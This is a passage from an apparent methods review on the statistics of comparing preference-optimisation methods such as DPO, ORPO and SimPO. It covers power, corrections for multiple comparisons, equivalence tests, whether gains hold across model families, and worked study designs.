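Li's largest experiment compared DPO with 19 variants of it on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model. Li trained the model with each method using five seeds and tested all 100 resulting models on GSM8K. ORPO averaged 53.9% with a standard deviation of 0.60 points, and DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.27 points.

Li used Welch's t-test, which suits methods whose runs differ in spread. For two methods with $k$ runs each, averages $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$, and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, it expresses the difference in standard errors:

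$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/k}}$$

ORPO's lead of 4.12 points has a standard error of 1.05, so $t$ is 3.92. If researchers knew the true spreads, they could look this value up on a bell curve and get a p-value of about 0.0001. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, and an estimate that happens to be too low makes $t$ too large. The test allows for this by using a curve with heavier tails, the t-distribution. The fewer the degrees of freedom $\nu$, the heavier the tails:

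$$\nu = \frac{(k-1)(s_A^2 + s_B^2)^2}{s_A^4 + s_B^4}$$

Here $\nu$ is about 4.6, and the p-value is 0.013. This p-value is more than a hundred times larger than a normal distribution would give, because the spreads are uncertain.

Welch's test still assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) tried several tests on simulated scores with different distributions. When one method's scores were skewed and more spread out than the other's, even the better tests gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bootstrapping over runs did much worse in small samples, and they advise against it with fewer than 50 runs.

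### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A non-significant result can mean that two methods are equal or that the study was too small to detect the difference between them. A study's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the study can detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

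With many runs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, the figure used earlier for judges and seeds. With five runs per method it is about 3.2, because $t$ must exceed 2.31 instead of 1.96 and the spread is uncertain. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.63 standard deviations, so the smallest detectable difference is about 2.0 standard deviations. The 2019 guide suggests more runs for an effect of that size, slightly over ten per method, perhaps because its simulations included scores that weren't bell-shaped. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between his reinforcement-learning runs, and calculates that detecting a 2-point gain would take 99 runs per method.

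Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models that agree on 90% of questions and truly differ by 2 points. A test with 500 questions has about 25% power. Only an unusually large gap reaches significance, so significant results exaggerate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. When power is very low, a significant result can favour the worse model.

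Card and colleagues also estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests. On MRPC, the minimum detectable effect was 1.6 points, but papers that claimed a new best score reported an average gain of only 0.6. On RTE, it was 1.2 points, and the average claimed gain was 3.9. Across all the comparisons they collected, they predicted that 46% had adequate power. These figures account only for the limited number of test examples, and variation between runs would raise the minimum detectable effects.

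Researchers should calculate power before an experiment, using a difference they would care about. Card and colleagues point out that power calculated from the observed difference is only the p-value in another form.

### Correcting for 19 comparisons

Li compared each of the 19 variants with DPO. If no variant truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

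The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{19} \approx 0.0026$$

Each test then has at most a 0.26% chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive across the 19 tests is at most 5%. ORPO's p-value of 0.0134 is about five times too large to pass. SimPO's difference from DPO passes easily, but SimPO scored 11.54 points lower. Li therefore reports that no variant beat DPO and that SimPO was significantly worse.

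Bonferroni is strict because it guards against even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives rank $i$ a threshold of $0.05 \times i/19$. Researchers find the largest $i$ whose p-value is within its threshold and count that result and all those ranked before it as significant. The table applies this procedure to the six smallest p-values. Li lists SimPO's p-value as 0.0000, and the published averages and spreads give about 0.00003.

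| Variant | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −11.54 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| ORPO | +4.12 | 0.0134 | 0.0026 | 0.0053 |
| DPOP | +3.85 | 0.0189 | 0.0026 | 0.0079 |
| AlphaPO | −8.08 | 0.0204 | 0.0026 | 0.0105 |
| SPPO | +2.84 | 0.0521 | 0.0026 | 0.0132 |
| IPO | +2.59 | 0.0614 | 0.0026 | 0.0158 |

The other 13 p-values range from 0.08 to 0.94, also above their thresholds, so only SimPO differs significantly from DPO under either procedure. This agreement depends on the 5% limit. If researchers tolerated 10% false positives among their findings, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds would double and the first four variants would pass. ORPO and DPOP would then count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse.

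The 19 tests aren't independent, because they all use the same five DPO runs. If those runs happened to score a point too low, every variant would look a point better than it is. With equal spreads, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5. The Bonferroni guarantee holds whatever the correlation, but the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers only independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. A stricter version that covers any form of dependence divides the thresholds by about 3.5, and SimPO still passes.

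Runs of a shared baseline are also more valuable than those of any single variant, because every comparison uses them. Li could have used 24 of the same 100 runs for DPO and four for each variant. If all the spreads were equal, the standard error of every difference would have been about 15% smaller.

### What five runs could detect

Li concludes that changes to the loss function have negligible effects, of about 1 point, and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. Li supports this by claiming that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, which the paper equates with 0.8 standard deviations. That claim is wrong, because a test at the 5% level with five runs per method has only about 20% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Reaching 80% would take 26 runs per method.

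The standard deviations in the sweep were also larger than the claim implies. If 1 point were 0.8 standard deviations, the standard deviation would be 1.25 points, but DPO's was 2.27, which is typical of the 20 methods. The next table uses 2.27 points for both methods in a comparison.

| | At the 5% level | At the corrected level, 0.26% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.4 |
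| Minimum detectable effect, in points | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Power to detect a true gain of 1 point | 10% | under 1% |
| Power to detect a true gain of 4 points | 68% | 17% |
| Runs per method to detect 1 point with 80% power | 82 | 155 |

With typical spreads, a variant had to lead DPO by about 6.2 points to pass the corrected threshold. A new loss that truly added 4 points would therefore have missed it about five times out of six. No variant beat DPO significantly, which is consistent with none being better, but also with several being better by amounts that matter in practice.

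DPO's spread in the sweep is also hard to interpret for another reason. The sampler fault made DPO's scores identical across seeds elsewhere in Li's paper, and most of the methods in the sweep show signs of the same fault. Identical models should give identical scores when they always pick the most probable token, yet the smallest standard deviation in the sweep is 0.60 points. The paper doesn't explain the source of this variation. If it came from something other than training, the p-values don't test whether the training methods differ.

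Whether ORPO's result is significant depends largely on DPO's spread. In the three runs with the fault fixed, DPO's standard deviation was 0.75 points. If the sweep had shown that spread and the same averages, $t$ for ORPO would have been about 9.6, far beyond the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons. With so few runs, though, 0.75 isn't clearly different from the sweep's standard deviation of 2.27.

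### Whether the loss functions differed

Researchers can test whether loss functions matter by comparing every variant with DPO. They can also use an analysis of variance to test whether all the methods have the same true average. This compares the spread of the methods' averages with the spread that run noise alone would produce.

Leaving out SimPO and AlphaPO, which had by far the lowest averages, favours the conclusion that losses hardly matter. Even so, the averages of the other 18 methods, including DPO, have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while run noise alone would produce only about 1.1 (p far below 0.001). Subtracting the noise leaves a true standard deviation between methods of about 2.2 points. This calculation relies on the same unexplained spreads and so has the same weakness, but taken at face value, Li's data suggest sizeable differences between methods.

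Those differences may not come from the losses. Each loss ran with only one combination of settings, and the shared data order could have suited some losses better than others. SimPO's result is especially doubtful because Li lists a β of 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO, and that value is much weaker in SimPO, which divides by answer length. The sweep shows that SimPO did badly with these settings on this model, but not how it would do after tuning.

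The corrected runs give better evidence that IPO and DPO differ. IPO's average was 3.2 points above DPO's, and all three IPO scores were higher than all three DPO scores. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.8 points. The corrected runs include four comparisons with DPO (SFT, IPO, KTO and SimPO), so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, and the p-value is only just below it. IPO also led by 2.6 points in the sweep. Three runs per loss on one model and one test are not much, but this is evidence against the view that the choice of loss changes the score by only about a point.

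A follow-up study could have much more statistical power at little cost. If researchers retrained only DPO and the four promising variants from the sweep (ORPO, DPOP, SPPO and IPO) with new seeds, they would have four comparisons instead of 19. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take about 31 runs per method, or 155 in total. At 20 minutes a run and $3 an hour, the training would cost about $155.

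### The parallel with image generators

Li compares the result with an earlier study of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to make images and a second to tell them from real ones. By 2017, researchers had proposed many alternatives to the original loss functions. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GANs on four image datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), using nearly the same network architecture throughout. For each method on each dataset, they tried 100 random configurations, then retrained the best one 50 times with new seeds.

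"Are GANs Created Equal?" found no evidence that any method consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN, an early version. Most methods could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and a weaker method with a large search budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. The paper concluded that researchers should report the distribution of results for a given budget, because the best score alone means little.

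The study had equal searches and ten times as many repeated runs per method as Li's sweep, so its null result deserves more weight. Its published averages still differ widely. They are Fréchet Inception Distances, which measure how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the non-saturating GAN scored 55.0 and a variant, WGAN-GP, scored 30.0. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the order reversed, with 6.8 for the non-saturating GAN and 20.3 for WGAN-GP.

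Another variant, WGAN, had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets. The gap on MNIST was 0.1, which is within the noise. The other three gaps were between 3.3 and 13.7, and with 50 runs per method each is at least seven standard errors. These figures exclude some failed runs, and another random search might have found different configurations. Even so, Lucic and colleagues' results show that the effect of the loss varied between datasets and that tuning could often make up for it, not that the loss made no difference. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark of 30 GANs, also found differences. It reports that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, though those two models also differ in architecture.

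### Showing that two methods are equal

A claim that two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in either direction, and the data must be strong enough to reject it.

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one checking whether the difference is above $-\delta$ and the other whether it is below $+\delta$. Both must be significant at the 5% level. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, as the tutorial *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, because the true difference can't be below $-\delta$ and above $+\delta$ at once. Researchers get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The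 interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its end.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used an equivalence test to compare ratings of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The margin was 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is inside the margin, so the two models' ratings were equivalent by this test. The result applies only to these two models, and a claim about two training methods would need repeated training runs.

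Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because almost any two methods count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, then checked whether its conclusions also held with margins of 3 and 7 points.

Li claims that losses differ by only about 1 point, which suggests an equivalence margin of 1 point. The variant closest to DPO in the sweep replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, and its average was 0.11 points higher. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +2.9, so even this pair fails the equivalence test. For ORPO the interval is 2.0 to 6.3, which lies entirely outside the margin.

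Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs each method needs. For 80% power, and if the two methods are truly identical, it is

$$k \ge \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a spread of 2.27 points and a margin of 1 point, the comparison needs about 90 runs per method after a small-sample adjustment. If the true difference were half the margin, it would need nearly three times as many runs, because the interval would have less room on one side.

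The spread in this formula is hard to estimate from a small pilot study. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test failed to show equivalence within 0.01. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Their formula gave a requirement of 12 runs per method, but the 95% interval for that number went from 4 to 3,542 because the four existing runs gave such a poor estimate of the spread. They recommend planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread instead of the pilot's figure.

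At 90 runs per method, testing all 20 of Li's losses for equivalence would take 1,800 runs. Training would cost about $1,800 at 1.5 billion parameters and $32,000 at 7 billion. Showing that all 19 variants match DPO would take even more runs, because all 19 tests would have to succeed.

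## What it means for a gain to hold across models, and how to test it

Ninety runs per method on one small Qwen model could show which method works better on that model, but would give no direct evidence about Llama or a Qwen model ten times larger. Researchers have to repeat the comparison on other models. They also need to decide in advance what would count as the same result, because a "consistent" gain can mean at least four things.

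### Four claims about consistency

- **Same sign:** the method beats its rival on every model tested.
- **Similar size:** the gain is about as large on one model as on another.
- **Stable ranking:** all the methods in the comparison finish in the same order on every model.
- **Positive average:** the gain would be above zero on average over models that nobody has tested yet.

The invented scores below show how these claims can come apart. Suppose there is no measurement error. Numbers in brackets are gains over DPO.

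| Model | DPO | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1, 2B | 20 | 21 (+1) | 23 (+3) | 26 (+6) |
| Family 1, 8B | 35 | 36 (+1) | 37 (+2) | 39 (+4) |
| Family 2, 2B | 15 | 23 (+8) | 18 (+3) | 19 (+4) |
| Family 2, 8B | 30 | 32 (+2) | 34 (+4) | 28 (−2) |

All three methods gain 3 points on average. Method B gains a similar amount on every model. Method A also beats DPO on every model, but most of its average gain comes from one of them. Method C loses to DPO on the fourth model. The best method also varies by model: C on both models in the first family, A on the third model and B on the fourth.

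If the four models were a random sample of all models, the 95% interval for the average gain across all models would be 1.7 to 4.3 points for B, −2.4 to 8.4 for A and −2.5 to 8.5 for C. Only B's results support a positive average gain. Method A beat DPO on all four models, but its gains vary so much that its average across all models could be zero.

Whether two gains are similar in size also depends on the scale. An improvement from 5% to 10% and one from 45% to 50% are both 5 points, but the first more than doubles the odds of a win and the second raises them by 22%. Converting scores to odds can also make unequal gains look equal. A model that already scores 97% can't gain 5 points. A change of sign is more robust, because no scale that preserves the order of scores can turn a loss into a gain.

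### The method-by-model interaction

A simple equation separates the influences on a score. For method $i$ on model $j$ in run $r$,

$$s_{ijr} = \mu + M_j + T_i + I_{ij} + R_{ijr} + P_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_j$ is how far model $j$ scores above or below it with a typical method, and $T_i$ is the method's advantage averaged over models. The method-by-model interaction $I_{ij}$ is the extra amount by which this method suits this model. $R$ is the error from the training run and $P$ the error from the prompts. Subtracting one method's average score from another's on the same model removes $\mu$ and $M_j$, and leaves

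$$g_j = \delta + d_j + e_j$$

The observed gain on model $j$ is $g_j = \delta + d_j + e_j$, where $\delta$ is the average gain, $d_j$ is the model's departure from that average, and $e_j$ is the combined error. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $d_j$ across models. The gains are similar in size if $\tau$ is small, and they have the same sign if $\delta + d_j$ is positive for every tested model. A stable ranking requires the sign of $\delta + d_j$ to be the same across models for every pair of methods. A positive average requires only that $\delta$ is above zero.

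With one run per method on each model, researchers can't tell an interaction between method and model from noise. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO averaged higher than SimPO on SmolLM-3B (4.70 to 4.59), but SimPO averaged higher on Llama 3.2 3B (6.62 to 6.45). Gaps this small could easily be noise, even though the ranking reversed.

If the error in each observed gain has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the variance of the observed gains is $\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2$ on average, so researchers who know $\sigma_e$ can subtract $\sigma_e^2$ to estimate $\tau^2$, the variance of the true gains. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on four starting models, and SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across them. Prompt error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points if the two methods' scores on each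 prompt were uncorrelated, or 1.8 if their correlation were 0.5. Variation between runs would add to either figure. The true gains may therefore have differed very little, although four models are too few to establish that.

### Why three sizes of one family aren't three independent tests

Models in a family share an architecture and a pretraining recipe, so a method that suits one of them for some peculiar reason will probably suit the others too. If the gains on any two models in a family have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ sizes are worth only

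$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent models when estimating the average gain over all families. With a correlation of 0.5, three sizes are worth 1.5 independent models, and with 0.8 they are worth 1.15. Adding sizes can never raise the total above $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even twenty sizes would be worth less than two independent models.

Some of the clearest evidence for such shared causes comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems, a different kind of training in which a program checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes experiments with random rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, so testing only Qwen could have led to the false conclusion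 that random rewards teach models mathematics.

One explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test problems. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same developer, but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. Testing more Qwen models would therefore have seemed to confirm the result while leaving the contamination in place. The cause is still disputed, because other researchers attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm or to the strength of the model.

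The chat template can also produce a difference between families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the template probably made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy look too low, because the base model wasn't used to it. Much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format, which only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without a template. The benefit also depended on earlier tuning, since the same training produced only marginal gains on the instruction-tuned version.

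Preference optimisation often starts from instruction-tuned models whose earlier training may be secret. Meng and colleagues couldn't tell whether their Mistral and Llama Instruct models had received SFT alone or full RLHF as well. They also built the preference pairs for each Instruct model from its own answers, so the two models had different training data. If a method improves one model more than the other, the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining data, the earlier tuning or the new preference data.

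Researchers can remove some of these differences by starting from base models, giving each the same SFT and preference data, and testing on problems written after the models' release, but they can't give Llama and Qwen the same pretraining. A comparison between families can show that a gain varies, but explaining why requires further experiments.

### Counting wins across models

The simplest test of consistency is the sign test, which counts the models on which a method beats its rival. If the methods were equally good and the models independent, the method would have a 0.5 probability of winning on each model. The probability of five wins out of five would be $0.5^5$, or 0.031, and that of three out of three would be 0.125. A comparison on three models therefore can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level by this test, however large the gains.

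These one-sided p-values are appropriate only if researchers named the expected winner in advance. A two-sided test doubles them, so five wins out of five give 0.0625, and significance at the 5% level requires six out of six. The table of critical values in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) lists five out of five as significant in a two-sided test, which contradicts the exact calculation above.

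The strength of the evidence that a gain holds across models depends heavily on how many independent models were tested. *MAPES* (2026) compares a new alignment pipeline with DPO and other methods on two sizes from each of two model families, and the new pipeline has the best average on all four models. Against any one rival, four wins out of four give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. If each family counts only once, two wins out of two give a p-value of 0.25.

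The sign test is also weak. A method that beats its rival on 80% of all models has only a 33% chance of winning on every model in a sample of five. Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the gains and losses together by size, then adds up the ranks for each separately. If a method wins on seven models out of eight, the two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.07 whatever the size of the loss. The Wilcoxon test gives 0.016 if the loss is the smallest of the eight differences, and 0.20 if it is the largest.

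A paper should report the gain on every model, including gains too small to be significant on their own. Some researchers count only the significant wins, but Demšar argues against this with an imaginary method that beats its rival on all of a thousand data sets, never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of those wins, but hardly all of them, and the same reasoning applies to gains across models.

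### Testing a ranking of several methods

Demšar's advice for comparing more than two methods is to rank them separately on each data set, then check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. Models can take the place of data sets. In the Friedman test, $k$ methods on $N$ models have average ranks $\bar{R}_i$, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_i \bar{R}_i^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

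In the invented table, the average ranks are 3.75 for DPO, 2.25 for A, and 2.0 for both B and C. The statistic is 5.1, below the roughly 7.8 needed for significance. DPO came last on three of the four models, but the ranks are too little evidence to conclude that the methods differ.

If the Friedman test is significant, researchers can use the Nemenyi test to identify which pairs of methods differ. With four methods, two differ significantly if their average ranks are at least $2.569\sqrt{20/(6N)}$ apart, where $N$ is the number of models. This threshold is 2.3 ranks with four models, and detecting a difference of one rank takes 22 models.

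*Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) criticises this second step because the result for two methods depends on which others are in the comparison. In the invented table, method B leads A by 0.25 ranks on average, but removing C doubles this lead to 0.5 without changing any score of A or B. A sign or Wilcoxon test on just the two methods, with a correction for the number of pairs, avoids this dependence.

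A significant Friedman test shows that the methods differ on average, but it doesn't show that their ranking is stable across models. One method can have a clearly better average rank and still lose on some models.

Researchers can also compare methods in groups. Gorbatovski and colleagues divided eight losses into four pairwise ones, which compare the two answers in a pair, and four pointwise ones, which push each answer's score up or down separately. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight losses, so if the four pairwise losses score highest, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. They obtained this p-value on every measure with Llama 3.1 8B. Because the sample consists of losses, the p-value is evidence only that the grouping matters on that model. They trained Mistral 7B to find out whether it also matters on another model.

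### Gains on at least some of the models

A claim about every model may be too ambitious, and a claim about at least one is hardly useful. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a test for the claims in between, that a method is better on at least $u$ of $N$ data sets. With models in place of data sets, researchers first calculate a p-value for each model and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The p-value for "at least $u$" is then

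$$p^{u/N} = (N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest. Suppose a method has p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 on four models.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least 1 model | 4 × 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Better on at least 2 models | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Better on at least 3 models | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Better on all 4 models | 1 × 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the 5% level, the method is better on at least three of the four models. To see where the multiplier comes from, suppose this claim is false because only two gains are real. The three smallest p-values must include at least one from the two models without a real gain. The chance that either of those models has a p-value of 0.02 or less is at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

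Researchers can use the Holm procedure to identify which models show a gain. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it identifies the first three models.

This formula is valid even when the tests depend on each other. Dror and colleagues also describe a more powerful version, based on Fisher's method of multiplying p-values, that is valid only for independent tests. The choice between them can change the result. If all four p-values were 0.04, Fisher's version would support a gain on all four models, while the formula above would support a gain on none.

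In a simulation by Dror and colleagues with 100 partly correlated data sets and no true differences, Fisher's version wrongly found at least one difference 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the formula above and 94% for counting p-values below 0.05. Models in a preference-optimisation study usually share their test prompts, judge and training data, so the safer formula is the right choice.

The test does not measure the size of the gains, and its result applies only to the models in the study. It also needs a valid p-value for each model. If the claim is about a training method, getting valid p-values requires several runs of each method on every model.

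### Averages over models not yet tested

To support a claim about untested language models, an analysis has to treat the tested ones as a sample. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend mixed-effects models, which combine fixed and random effects. Fixed effects represent things the experiment covers completely, such as the two methods being compared. Random effects represent things it only samples, such as the possible test sentences for a benchmark. Their random effects are test sentences and training settings, but the same equations work when the sample consists of language models.

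A company that will use only the four models it has tested can treat them as fixed. More seeds and prompts will then give it an increasingly exact average. If the four models represent a larger group, the interaction adds error of its own. Leaving out prompt error, the standard error of the average gain over $m$ independent models with $k$ runs per method is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{mk}}$$

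Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points across models, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With four models and one run per method on each, the standard error of the average gain is 2.1 points. Five runs reduce it to 1.6 and a hundred to 1.5. More runs can't reduce it below $3/\sqrt{4} = 1.5$ points. Halving that limit takes 16 models.

With only four models, the average gain must also exceed 3.18 standard errors to be significant, because four gains give a poor estimate of $\tau$. In this example, the observed average would have to be about 4.8 points.

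More seeds do help researchers find out how much the models differ. Hagmann and colleagues recommend calculating the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the things being measured. For gains, this share is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. In the same example, it is 53% with one run per method and 85% with five. On a scale they cite, 53% is moderate reliability and 85% is good.

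A positive average doesn't guarantee a gain on the next model. If gains across models follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 3, about one model in six will do worse with the new method. A developer training a particular model should care about this spread as much as the average, and may need to run a small comparison of their own.

The calculation also assumes that the tested models are a random sample, but researchers choose popular open models that fit on their hardware. An average over 2024 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about a 2026 model fifty times larger, and no formula can correct for that.

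Researchers can test whether a method's gain depends on model size by adding the number of parameters to the equation. Hagmann and colleagues do the same with properties of the test data, such as how readable a sentence is. Fitting a trend requires several sizes per family. *MAPES* has only two, so it does not fit one.

### A worked design for comparing two methods

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method beats DPO in general, on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They could set up the study as follows:

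| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Families | 6, from different developers |
| Sizes per family | 2, near 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Base models, all with the same SFT and preference data |
| Tuning | 9 configurations per method on each model, scored on 500 prompts |
| Final runs | 3 new seeds per method on each model |
| Final test | 1,000 other prompts, the same for every model |

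Tuning takes 12 × 2 × 9 = 216 runs and the final comparison takes 12 × 2 × 3 = 72, for a total of 288. There are also 12 SFT runs. The researchers report only the final runs.

The minimum detectable effect depends on four spreads, which they have to assume in advance. Let the true gain vary between families with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between sizes within a family by a further 1.5. Let the spread between runs be 1.5 points. In *MAPES*, the standard deviations over three seeds were mostly below 1 point, while Li reports about 1.8 points for both SimPO and KTO in the corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, which becomes 2.2 with $k-1$ as the divisor. With 1,000 prompts, two methods with win rates near 40% and a correlation of 0.6 have a paired prompt error of 1.4 points. For $F$ families, $S$ sizes and $k$ seeds,

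$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{family}}^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{size}}^2}{FS} + \frac{2\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{FSk} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}^2}{FS} = 0.667 + 0.188 + 0.125 + 0.163 = 1.143$$

The standard error is 1.07 points, and more than half of its square comes from the differences between families. The researchers average the gains within each family and apply a t-test to the six averages. With so few, an 80% chance of significance requires a true gain of 3.5 standard errors instead of 2.8. The same runs can test other claims too, each with its own minimum detectable effect at the 5% level:

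| Claim | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|
| The average gain over these 12 models is above zero | 1.5 |
| The average gain over untested families is above zero | 3.8 |
| The average gain differs between the small and large models | 4.9 |
| The gain on one particular model is above zero | 5.5 |

Researchers should name their main claim before training anything, because testing all four claims and reporting the best result would bring back the multiple-comparisons problem.

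The minimum detectable effect of 3.8 points depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation between families. It would be 2.8 points if that standard deviation were 1 point, and 6.2 if it were 4. Published results are a poor guide to which value to assume. SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, including noise, across Meng and colleagues' four models. Across Li's four Qwen sizes, the difference on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 5.4 points and changed sign.

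The calculation also treats prompt error as independent between models. If some prompts happen to favour one method on every model, averaging over models won't remove that error, and a t-test on the family averages won't detect it. Only more prompts, or prompts from a second benchmark, would help.

At Li's training times and price, the 288 runs would take about 910 hours on an H100 and cost $2,700, excluding SFT and evaluation. Li's study used about 240 runs, all on one model family. A larger preference dataset would raise the cost steeply. If every run took 99 hours, as training did at 4 billion parameters in the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the 288 runs would cost about $86,000.

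If the researchers have money left over, they should add families before seeds. Using ten seeds instead of three would add 168 runs and reduce the minimum detectable effect for untested families from 3.8 points to 3.6. Testing twelve families at one size each would reduce it to 2.8 points with no additional runs, but the researchers could not then compare sizes within a family.

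## What studies across model sizes have found

Researchers have applied preference optimisation to models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and it usually raises scores by a lot. It is much less clear whether one method keeps its lead over another as models grow. The two main comparisons stop at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and they appear to disagree about SimPO.

### Gains over the starting model

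The table below shows scores before and after DPO for five models. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 3B and 8B Llama models on general preference data and the two Qwen models on maths preference pairs. The 405B scores come from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which published a complete training recipe for Llama 3.1 models. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates. The last column shows by how much DPO multiplied the odds of a win or a right answer.

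| Model | Benchmark | SFT model | After DPO | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 19.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 83.0 | 16.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 71.6 | 87.3 | 15.7 | 2.7 |

All five gains are at least eight times their standard errors, so neither the choice of prompts nor the random seed plausibly explains them. The gain on AlpacaEval is three times as large at 405B as at 3B when measured in points, but shows no trend when measured in odds. The 405B model was also trained on different SFT and preference data from the two smaller Llama models, so even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to size.

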